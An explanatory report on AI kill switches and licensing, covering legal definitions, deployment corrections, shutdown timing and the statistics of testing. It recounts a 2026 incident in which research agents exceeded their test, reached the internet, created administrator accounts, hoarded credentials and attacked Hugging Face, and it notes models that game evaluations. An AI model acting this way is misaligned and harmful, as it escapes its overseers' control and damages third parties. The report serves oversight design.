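# Kill-switch testing and licensing for high-risk AI systems

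## What kill switches and licences are

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, a kill switch is the technical means and the procedure people use to stop a deployed AI system, in whole or in part. A licence is permission that a company must obtain from a public authority before it begins an activity, such as offering an AI system to the public. The permission carries conditions, and the authority can suspend or revoke it.

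A large AI service usually has no single button or plug that shuts it down. In *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), the German broadcaster DW described a company disabling or throttling (slowing down) a number of technical processes. Someone also has to notice that the system is misbehaving, someone with the authority has to decide to stop it, and engineers have to carry out the decision and confirm that it worked. For a partial stop, the company might slow the system, disable one capability, suspend some accounts or return to an earlier version. Such a set of milder measures is called a graduated response.

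"Licence" is also ambiguous. Developers who publish a model often attach a copyright licence, which sets the terms on which other people may use it. In this report, a licence means official permission of the kind that airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks need. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, found that the rules in such industries tend to require a company to get the government's permission first, report to the government regularly afterwards, and follow rules that make the activity safer.

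In control before deployment, the authority uses test results to predict whether a system will be safe enough once people use it. For AI, this evidence is weaker than one would like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report*, prepared with help from over 100 experts, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Risk can also change after approval, because users and developers find new ways to get more out of a model already on the market.

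Intervention after deployment depends less on forecasting because it responds to something that has happened or is under way. But somebody must detect the problem in time, and by then some harm may already have occurred and customers may depend on the system. A kill switch is also only partly an "after" measure, because the company has to build it and decide who may use it before it is needed. Fines and lawsuits come even later and may deter other companies, but a fine does not by itself stop a running system.

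### How a frontier model is deployed

Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How a developer distributes such a model to users determines what can be licensed and what can be switched off.

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers. For a leading model, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The trained weights are stored as files, which a developer can copy like any others. The developer, or a cloud company that it pays, puts the model into service by loading copies of the weights onto servers in data centres. Each running copy takes in requests and computes answers, which is called inference.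 A popular model needs many copies running at once, so turning off one server has little effect on the model as a whole.

Users usually deal with a system rather than a bare model. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content and access to the web. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built from several models. People usually reach a system through a website or an app, while other companies' software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A company can use an API to build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and the customers who use the chatbot may not know whose model it runs on.

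Developers also increasingly add "scaffolding" to models, which is software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue a goal and act on the world through tools. A model with scaffolding is called an agent. An agent might run code, send messages or change records on machines that its developer does not own, so some of its effects can continue after the model stops running.

"Stop the system" can refer to one customer's account, one agent, one product or the model underneath all of them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill that is not yet law, would require a company to keep separate abilities to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down.

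All of this assumes that the developer holds the only copies of the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer's kill switch cannot reach it. Weights can also escape without the developer's consent. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared only with researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. The developer's kill switch is of little use against such copies, and only a control that applied before the release could have prevented their spread.

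The same example is relevant to when a licence should begin to apply, because thieves can take weights before any deployment. Developers also commonly try out a model on a small scale or use it internally before they sell it, which blurs the line between developing and deploying. Anderljung and colleagues therefore discuss two possible licences, one to deploy a frontier model widely and another to develop it. The deployment licence is closer to what other industries have. A drug maker, for example, may research a compound for years but must test it properly before selling it.

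### From disclosure to licence

A government can exert some control over AI developers with milder instruments than a licence. The instruments below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much they restrict a developer's access to the market. Anderljung and colleagues discuss versions of all of them, mostly as measures that a government could combine.

| Instrument | What happens | May deployment begin without a yes from the authority? |
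|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes or reports information about its model and how it made it | Yes |
| Registration | The developer enters itself or its model on an official list | Yes, once it has registered |
| Audit | An examiner checks the developer against a safety or risk-management framework | Yes, though bad findings may bring penalties |
| Certification | A body attests that the developer or the model meets a standard | Yes, if the certificate is voluntary |
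| Licence | The authority examines an application and grants or refuses permission | No |

The question in the last column separates a licence from the other instruments more reliably than their names do. If the law forbids the sale of a product without a certificate, the certificate has the effect of a licence. Registration can come to have the same effect. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its stock. Permits and export authorisations can also work like this. "Licence-like approval" is a convenient term for any rule that has the effect of a licence under another name.

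Some rules are hard to classify. Suppose a developer must notify an authority and may go ahead if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. By the test in the table, this is not a licence, because the developer doesn't need a reply. But if the authority can make a binding objection in that time, the rule may differ little from a licence in practice.

Penalties can accompany any of the five. An authority can fine a developer for a false disclosure or a missed audit, publish its name, or in serious cases bar it from the market. Anderljung and colleagues contrast such enforcement, which punishes a breach after it occurs, with licensing, which they call more anticipatory and preventative. They think licensing is justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

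### Two meanings of "high-risk"

In law and policy, "high-risk" has two main meanings, so people who agree that high-risk AI needs strict control may have different systems in mind.

In one sense of the term, which the European Union's AI Act uses, a system is high-risk mainly because of what people use it for, such as sorting job applications, scoring someone's creditworthiness, marking exams, running critical infrastructure, or serving as a safety component in a product that the law already regulates. A small, simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk in this sense, even if nobody fears it could help build a weapon, because its mistakes affect people who have a lot to lose and little chance to object.

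The other meaning concerns what a model can do, whatever its present use. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out highly damaging cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such a capability. They exclude narrow systems, even harmful ones such as a program for designing toxic compounds, because they think more targeted rules suit those better.

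The AI Act also covers general capability, under a different term, "systemic risk". Bengio and colleagues note that the Act defines this as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". They use "systemic risks" differently, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as disruption of the labour market.

It is harder for a law to define systems by their capability than by their use. A regulator can usually find out whether a bank uses a program to score borrowers, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous in general. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their own definition is not precise enough for regulation, and they suggest starting with models trained on a very large amount of computing power. Bills tend to use proxies like this. The US House of Representatives bill on kill switches covers systems developed with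 computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

These figures are easy to check and spare small companies, but they are only loosely related to danger. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, labour and computing, so a threshold of $100 million probably covers the leading developers today. But better data and new methods can produce a strong model for less money. Recent gains have also come increasingly from extra computing while a model answers, which a threshold based on development cost would not count.

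The meaning of "high-risk" affects who has to act. Rules about sensitive uses fall largely on whoever builds or runs the product, and a shutdown would usually stop only that product. Rules about dangerous capability fall on the model's developer, and shutting down the model could stop every product other companies have built on it. A system can be high-risk in both senses, such as when a hospital uses a frontier model to decide which patients doctors see first.

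### Why the two controls belong together

A licensing authority can make a working kill switch a condition of the licence. The developer would then have to show before deployment that it can stop the system, and the authority could withdraw the licence if the kill switch later failed. An order to shut down a licensed system also effectively suspends its licence, because the company may no longer do what the licence allowed.

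A licence requirement can work as a kill switch, as one did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee. Formally this was a demand for prior permission, but the models were already in service. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that to be sure of complying it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans.

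The department later let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). When the department withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models, it kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a letter that techpartner.news described in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Like the power to revoke a licence, this right means that a system already in use can still be restricted.

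Anthropic understood the directive to be based on a narrow method of getting around Fable's safeguards, and it disputed those grounds. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted that power to come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet this standard.

Both controls rose on the political agenda in 2026, largely because of this episode and the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. Ted Lieu's office cited both incidents as the problems the AI Kill Switch Act addresses in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The November midterm elections then gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and many of them want binding rules for frontier models. AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia,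 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that, as of 4 December, several bills and drafts were circulating, with no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

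## What it means to shut down a deployed AI system

Several bills before Congress would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, but it is less clear what they would have to shut down. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) lists this among the points that remain "dangerously unclear". Copies of a frontier model may run on machines owned by several companies, and an agent may have started further work elsewhere. Stopping all of it takes several actions, and different people often control them.

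### What has to stop

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop computation | The running copies of the model on the developer's servers | Programs that an agent has already started on other machines |
| End user access | New requests from customers | The developer's own use of the model, and tasks already under way |
| Halt agents at work | The agents' current tasks | The passwords and keys that the agents collected, which still work |
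| Revoke credentials | Entry to the accounts and machines those credentials opened | The agents themselves, which may find another way in |
| Disable copies on other clouds | The copies that partners and cloud companies run | Any copy that nobody has listed |
| Move dependent services to a fallback | Customers' reliance on the stopped system | The original fault, if the fallback shares it |

Each of these actions can succeed while another fails. When Anthropic cut off its customers in June, for example, it still held the models and could restore access later. What happens to an agent when access ends depends on where it runs. If it runs on the customer's machine and calls the model through an API, it loses the model at once. If the developer hosts it, it may continue a long task after its user has lost access, unless someone stops the task too. If the agent has scheduled a program on another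 company's server, that program will start on time even if the model has stopped running.

People shutting down an AI agent can easily forget its credentials, which are passwords, digital keys or tokens that a computer accepts as proof of identity. A credential often works for anyone who presents it until it expires or the issuer cancels it. In its technical report on the July breach of Hugging Face (2026), OpenAI recorded that its agents had obtained some access tokens valid for a year. Stopping an agent does not cancel tokens like these, and another agent that finds them can use them.

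Shutting down copies on other companies' machines depends partly on record-keeping. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises developers to track who can use a model, which partners hold the full model and where it runs. Without these records, a developer that shuts down its own servers may leave a partner's copies running. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argued that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

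Customers also need a replacement for the stopped system. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. An earlier version is a good fallback only if it doesn't have the same defect, and in an emergency nobody may know whether it does. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing previous versions along with the current one.

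A customer usually can't cut the power to a deployed AI system, because the system doesn't run on the customer's premises, as the lawyer Nikki Bhargava pointed out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. A developer or cloud company can, but cutting power to one data centre may achieve little. Developers spread a popular model over several sites partly so that the service survives the loss of one. The software that distributes requests sends them to the remaining copies, and users may notice only slower answers. The weights are still stored elsewhere, so engineers or automatic recovery software can load new copies.

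Cutting power to a data centre may also take down other companies' websites, payment systems or medical records hosted in the same building. An abrupt cut can also destroy records that investigators need. O'Brien and colleagues include powering off among their options, but only for the "relevant parts" of a data centre. It makes most sense as a last resort, when responders no longer trust the software commands that would normally stop the model. This could happen, as OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's own computing infrastructure in July.

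### Two legal definitions

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill better known as SB 1047, defined "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation" of a covered model's training, of the model itself and of all its "derivatives". Derivatives included plain copies, copies with limited further training and copies combined with other software, so a chatbot or agent built on the model would have counted. But the model and its derivatives had to stop only if they were "controlled by a developer".

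The bill would have required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and to describe in writing the conditions under which it would use this capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The European Union's AI Act covers stopping in Article 14, on human oversight of systems that are high-risk because of their use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, point 4(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to "intervene in the operation" or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows the system "to come to ...". The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how elaborate the stop function has to be.

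The shutdown in SB 1047 was broader than the stop in Article 14. It covered the model and everything under the developer's control that used it, including training still in progress. Article 14 covers one system while it is in use and gives the stop function to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a bank stops its credit-scoring system under Article 14, the underlying model can keep running for every other organisation that uses it.

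SB 1047 and the AI Act also differ in the result they require. SB 1047's "cessation" refers only to the model. A separate clause required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Act makes the safe state part of the stop function itself, so a system that halts but leaves a machine in a dangerous position has not met the requirement. However, Article 14 does not define "safe state" or set a time limit, and SB 1047's "promptly" was hardly more precise about timing.

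Neither text mentions the credentials an agent holds or the jobs it has started elsewhere. Article 14 can be read to cover them, since a system is hardly in a safe state while jobs it started are still doing damage. SB 1047 is harder to read that way, because the model itself would have stopped operating. A better definition would probably cover copies and derivatives, as SB 1047 does, and require the system to be left in a safe state, as the AI Act does.

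### Measures short of a full stop

O'Brien and colleagues call the measures a developer can take after release "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups. A developer can restrict users, by blocking some or admitting only those on an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour. It can restrict capabilities, by filtering dangerous outputs, reducing the amount of text the model can process at once, or limiting how far it may act on its own. It can prohibit uses where a failure would do serious damage, or block the model's access to tools such as a web browser.

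The fifth group is shutdown. The developer can withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the machines that run it, destroy the model and its associated systems, or forbid a new release until an independent review approves one. These measures differ in how reversible they are, since a company can reverse a market withdrawal in an afternoon but can't restore weights after destroying every copy.

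Developers can combine these measures to suit the fault. In one of the paper's examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to approved safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. This contains further misuse of the same kind, but it can't recall a design the user has already sent to others.

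One argument for milder measures is that they affect fewer customers, so a company can more easily take them on weak evidence. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate more once many other products relied on a model. They also recommended that developers write exceptions into service contracts, because a company that had guaranteed uninterrupted service could feel pressure to put a dangerous model back online.

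But a partial measure works only if responders understand the problem well enough to know what to restrict. The paper describes two hypothetical scenarios in which they do not. In one, attackers can get around a model's filters. The developer considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the other, an automatic limit cuts off most users when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. The remaining users still receive answers unrelated to their questions, so the security team shuts down the whole model without waking the chief executive.

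These scenarios illustrate the reasoning but are not evidence that the measures work. The institute's follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that the measures need agreed thresholds for their use, along with continuous logging and monitoring. A developer with many possible restrictions but no agreed thresholds must still debate during an emergency which ones to use.

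### The time it takes to stop

The time it takes to stop an AI system has four parts. Detection runs from the start of the dangerous behaviour until a person notices it or a monitoring tool flags it. Decision runs from then until someone with authority orders a stop. Execution lasts until engineers have carried out the order, and confirmation lasts until they have good evidence that nothing is still running. If the decision takes a week, a switch that works in one second does little to shorten the total.

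The Hugging Face incident shows how the parts of a shutdown fit together. No deployed product was at fault, and an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. But responders had to find the running agents and stop them, as they would with a deployed system, and OpenAI published unusually exact times. The table follows OpenAI's account, except for the date Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, which comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach). Times are in UTC.

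| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in OpenAI's research environment. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
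| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the active test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. |
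| 23 July | By this date, staff report all workloads that use the research model's family shut down. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which had still been running. |

OpenAI failed almost completely to detect the attack. The alert on 19 July came eight days after the attack began, and it concerned the agents' actions inside OpenAI. The company learned that these actions were connected to the attack a day later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this detail from OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

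In June, the weak point was the decision about whether to stop the test. Two weeks before the attack, the monitoring tool had raised an alert and responders had traced the activity to the right test, but they judged that the test could continue. An internal team had also noticed agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. A faster alarm or a better off switch would not have helped on either occasion, because nobody ordered a stop.

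On 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to investigate, decide what to do and stop the first runs. The agents were still active, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun to stop the runs. Early on 20 July they also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, shut down six sets of running software that models had launched, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages. Ending the test runs alone would not have removed any of these.

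Confirming that every copy had stopped took longest. By 23 July, staff had reported every workload in the model family shut down, but OpenAI dates the end of all related training and inference to 25 July. On 29 July it found another version still running, which may have gone unnoticed because it handled little traffic. The last known shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though the company owned the model, had never released it and was looking for copies on its own systems. Confirming the shutdown of a public model with copies at several cloud companies would probably be harder.

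Hugging Face ended the attack by closing off access at its end, but the agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days. Different companies stopped the harm and the system, and the harm stopped first. The sequence was reversed in early July. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and resumed tests on 7 July, and agents found another route to the internet a day later.

The later dates deserve some caution because the account of the shutdown is OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did engage outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

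After staff let a suspicious test continue in June, OpenAI changed its rule for uncertain cases. It now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI was also developing tools to halt all tests of a given kind across the company, and to end a test automatically if the people on call don't answer. The rule should help staff decide sooner and the tools should then stop tests faster, but neither would help OpenAI find a running copy that is missing from its records.

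OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after studying the incident in detail.

### Four hard cases

**A hosted chatbot** is the easiest to stop because the developer controls the weights and can refuse requests. Closing the chat website doesn't close the API, though, and partners with their own copies have to shut those down separately. A full shutdown as SB 1047 defined it would also have halted training, which may be unnecessary if the fault is in a filter or a single feature. Article 14 wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot unless it had a high-risk use.

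**An agent that has started jobs on outside systems** is harder to shut down safely. Suppose it has rented a server, scheduled a payment and begun to reorganise a customer's database. Under SB 1047's definition, the shutdown would be complete once the model stopped. But the server would keep running, the payment would go out, and the half-reorganised database might be worse than either the old or the new version. To reach a safe state, somebody has to know what the agent began, cancel what they can and finish or reverse the rest. This requires a log outside the agent's control.

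Giving each agent its own credentials also helps, because cancelling a shared credential cuts off harmless work along with the dangerous agent. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for an internal service. Most organisations seem poorly prepared for this. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked at organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact figure matters less than the general picture.

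Developers cannot apply most of these measures to an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models that people use through a developer's interface, and called the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. SB 1047's definition of a "full shutdown" covered only copies that the developer controlled. This was fair to developers, who could not have shut down other copies, but thousands of other people could have kept running the model after a full shutdown. The public would therefore have learned little from a shutdown about whether the danger had passed.

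Article 14 works somewhat better here because it gives the stop function to whoever uses the system. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can turn it off without the developer's help, but a criminal who runs the same model has no reason to do so. Cloud companies might refuse to host a dangerous copy, and O'Brien and colleagues note that providers of computing power may have unusual leverage over shutdown, but this wouldn't stop someone who has enough hardware to run the model themselves.

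The same independence can also help defenders. Hugging Face ended the July attack with help from an open-weight model from China, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. No developer or government could have withdrawn Hugging Face's copy of the model while it was responding to the attack.

Stopping a faulty system suddenly may harm a hospital or power grid more than letting it run for a few more minutes. If a model is balancing supply and demand on a grid, operators need to activate a fallback, check that it works and transfer control to it before they stop the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, conventional software or human operators as fallbacks, and want developers to agree the plan with safety-critical customers in advance. A human fallback depends on the staff available at the time, and people who haven't done a task by hand for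 a year may do it slowly.

Keeping such customers connected while everyone else loses access gives them time, but the model is still running, and an attacker who takes over one of their accounts can still reach it. Some uses may have no adequate fallback. O'Brien and colleagues mention the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a case where it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to plan for its removal.

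## What a shutdown test measures and how much it proves

A kill switch is almost never used. If an engineer accidentally breaks it in March, the service keeps running, and people may not notice the fault until an emergency in October. Companies can find such a fault earlier only by checking for it, and methods of checking differ greatly in cost and in what they can find.

### Five kinds of test

| Test | What the testers do | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
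|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read the shutdown plan, the list of running copies and the rules on who may give the order | Missing steps, or an order that only one person can give | Differences between the documents and the actual system |
| Component test | Try one part alone, such as the command that cancels an agent's credentials | A command that no longer works | Faults in how the parts work together |
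| Test under real load | Stop copies of the model that are serving customers | Commands too slow for thousands of copies, or a fallback that can't cope with the traffic | Slow or mistaken human decisions |
| End-to-end drill | Raise an alarm and continue until someone has confirmed the stop | Unanswered calls, unclear authority, poor confirmation | Problems that staff avoided because they had time to prepare |
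| Unannounced drill with part of the system broken | Start without warning, with a tool that responders normally rely on switched off | Hidden dependence on one tool or one person | Breakages that the testers didn't think of |

Different tests would have caught different faults in the July incident at OpenAI. The June alert sounded and staff traced it correctly, so separate tests of the alert and the tracing would have passed. Only a drill that required people to make decisions could have exposed the mistake of letting the activity continue. On 29 July, OpenAI found a model version still running. If that version was missing from the company's records, a reviewer reading them would have missed it. To find it, testers would have had to compare the records with other evidence of what was running, such as which chips were busy.

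Testers break part of the system on purpose because it may depend on something that its designers never considered. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes assessors who were checking moderately critical software. The developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured them that there was none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working as intended. They could have repeated their ordinary tests for years in a place with good reception without learning this. For a kill switch, the equivalent might be to block the company's login service or to keep the engineer who usually handles shutdowns out of the drill.

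Surprise matters because real alarms come at inconvenient times. OpenAI's alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, and the alert of 19 July came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. A drill on a Tuesday afternoon, with everyone at their desks and the instructions open, would show little about how staff would respond at such times.

A company can run automatic component tests after every software change. A full drill on the live service disconnects customers, so a company will probably hold one rarely, confine it to one region or use a replica of the system. A replica can differ from the live system in ways that change the test result.

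### What to measure

Testers need to define success before a test, or the company can call almost any result a success. Five measures cover most of what can go wrong.

Testers should measure the time to stop from the moment they simulate the dangerous behaviour. If they start the clock only when someone gives the order to stop, a company that takes days to notice a problem can still get a good result. The slowest result is more useful than the average, which can mislead. If a company stops the system in two minutes in nine drills and takes five hours in the tenth, its average is 32 minutes, which is far from the actual time in any of the drills.

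The share of copies stopped is the number of copies that testers confirm as stopped, divided by the number running when the order came. If 20,000 copies were running, a result of 99% leaves 200 running, and an agent may need only one. The number running at the start is harder to get right than the number stopped. If the company takes it from the same list that responders used to stop the copies, a copy missing from the list is counted in neither number, and the share can still be 100%.

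Testers measure the activity left after a shutdown by counting the scheduled jobs, working credentials and outside connections that remain at a fixed time, such as an hour later. They could also plant harmless ones before the drill. If responders find only 15 of 20 planted credentials, they have probably missed some real ones too.

A false trip is an unnecessary shutdown. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, separates "safe" failures, which can cause false trips, from dangerous failures, which can prevent a safety system from working when required. The terms fit AI less well, since a false trip isn't safe for a hospital that relies on the model. Reducing one kind of failure also tends to increase the other. OpenAI's new rule of pausing when in doubt should reduce missed emergencies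 but will probably cause more unnecessary pauses. If there are too many, staff may look for ways around the rule.

Recovery covers how long the company takes to restore the service, how much data it loses and whether the original fault comes back. A fast recovery can be a bad result, as when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests too soon in early July.

For the statistics below, testers have to reduce all this to a pass or a fail. A pass might require that every copy stops within 15 minutes of the alarm and that no credential still works an hour later.

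### How many successful tests support a claim

Suppose a shutdown mechanism has reliability R, meaning that it works with probability R each time someone needs it. Its probability of failure on demand is 1 − R. If the tests are independent, the mechanism passes n tests in a row with probability Rⁿ. A mechanism that works 90% of the time would pass ten tests in a row 35% of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that a mechanism is more than 90% reliable.

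To claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, testers need enough successes that a mechanism no better than R would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For R = 0.9, the right-hand side is 28.4, so 29 tests are needed. The table gives the results for other claims and for 99% confidence, where 0.01 replaces 0.05.

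| Claimed reliability | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence | Time for 95% confidence at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 | 2 years and 5 months |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 25 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 250 years |

Each additional nine in the claimed reliability multiplies the number of tests needed by about ten. By Ladkin's rule, showing a failure probability below one in 10ˣ takes about 3 × 10ˣ successes for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ for 99%. Engineers sometimes run this many tests. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

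Solved for R, the same formula becomes R = 0.05^(1/n), which gives the minimum reliability a company can claim with 95% confidence after n successful drills. After 12 successful monthly drills, it can claim only 78%. After one it can claim only 5%, so a company that announces a successful annual shutdown drill could still have a switch that fails most of the time.

Engineers usually know more about a switch than the results of its drills. To take that knowledge into account, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, prefer a Bayesian approach, in which the tester states a belief in advance and updates it with the results. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for a tester who begins with no knowledge. After n successes in n trials, that tester should give the next trial a probability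 of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 67% after one successful drill and 93% after 12, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. A tester who begins with a stronger belief will end with a stronger one, but then much of the confidence comes from the initial belief, which needs evidence of its own.

These numbers assume that no test fails. At 95% confidence, a plan that tolerates one failure needs 46 tests instead of 29 to support a claim of 90% reliability, and 473 instead of 299 to support 99%. The testers have to choose such a plan beforehand and leave the system unchanged after the failure, which few companies would do with a broken kill switch. A repaired system is a new version with no test record. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the practice for nuclear protection software is to correct the fault and restart testing from scratch.

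### When the arithmetic applies

The calculation depends on conditions that shutdown tests can easily violate.

The trials have to be independent. If a company runs 29 drills in one afternoon with the same staff, settings and data centre, whatever let the first drill succeed will probably let the others succeed too, so the company learns little more than it would from one. Tests of nuclear plant protection systems come close to independence because the systems return to the same starting state after each use, which lets testers run thousands of simulated demands quickly. Testers of an AI shutdown would likewise have to restore the system fully between trials, including any credentials the last drill cancelled.

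Test conditions have to match those of a real demand for shutdown. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that, for a nuclear plant, this means working out which events could trigger a shutdown, how often each occurs, and how temperatures, pressures and flows would change. AI companies have much less experience to draw on. A realistic set of demands would include a stolen customer account, a faulty update, and an agent with administrator access on a Sunday morning, but nobody knows in what proportions. Results from testing only stolen accounts would not apply to the other cases.

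The system also has to stay unchanged during the tests and afterwards. Even one unfamiliar input can invalidate a good record. Ladkin gives the example of software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs puts it into a hidden maintenance mode. Its past users never entered that combination, so its record is excellent, but a new customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures.

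Finally, testers must be able to recognise every failure. In a nuclear plant this is fairly simple, because the reactor either shuts down in response to a simulated accident or doesn't. If OpenAI's July shutdown had been a drill that ended on the 23rd, when staff had reported everything stopped, the testers would have wrongly recorded a success.

### Faults that appear between tests

A switch is most likely to work just after a successful test, and less likely as time passes and faults accumulate. The calculation so far leaves this out and treats the switch as equally likely to work on any day. Engineers who maintain emergency valves and alarms handle this problem with proof tests. *Proof testing* (Green, 2016) defines a proof test as a periodic test to detect dangerous hidden failures in a safety-related system so that someone can repair them. The main standard on the subject is IEC 61508,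 an international standard for the safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems.

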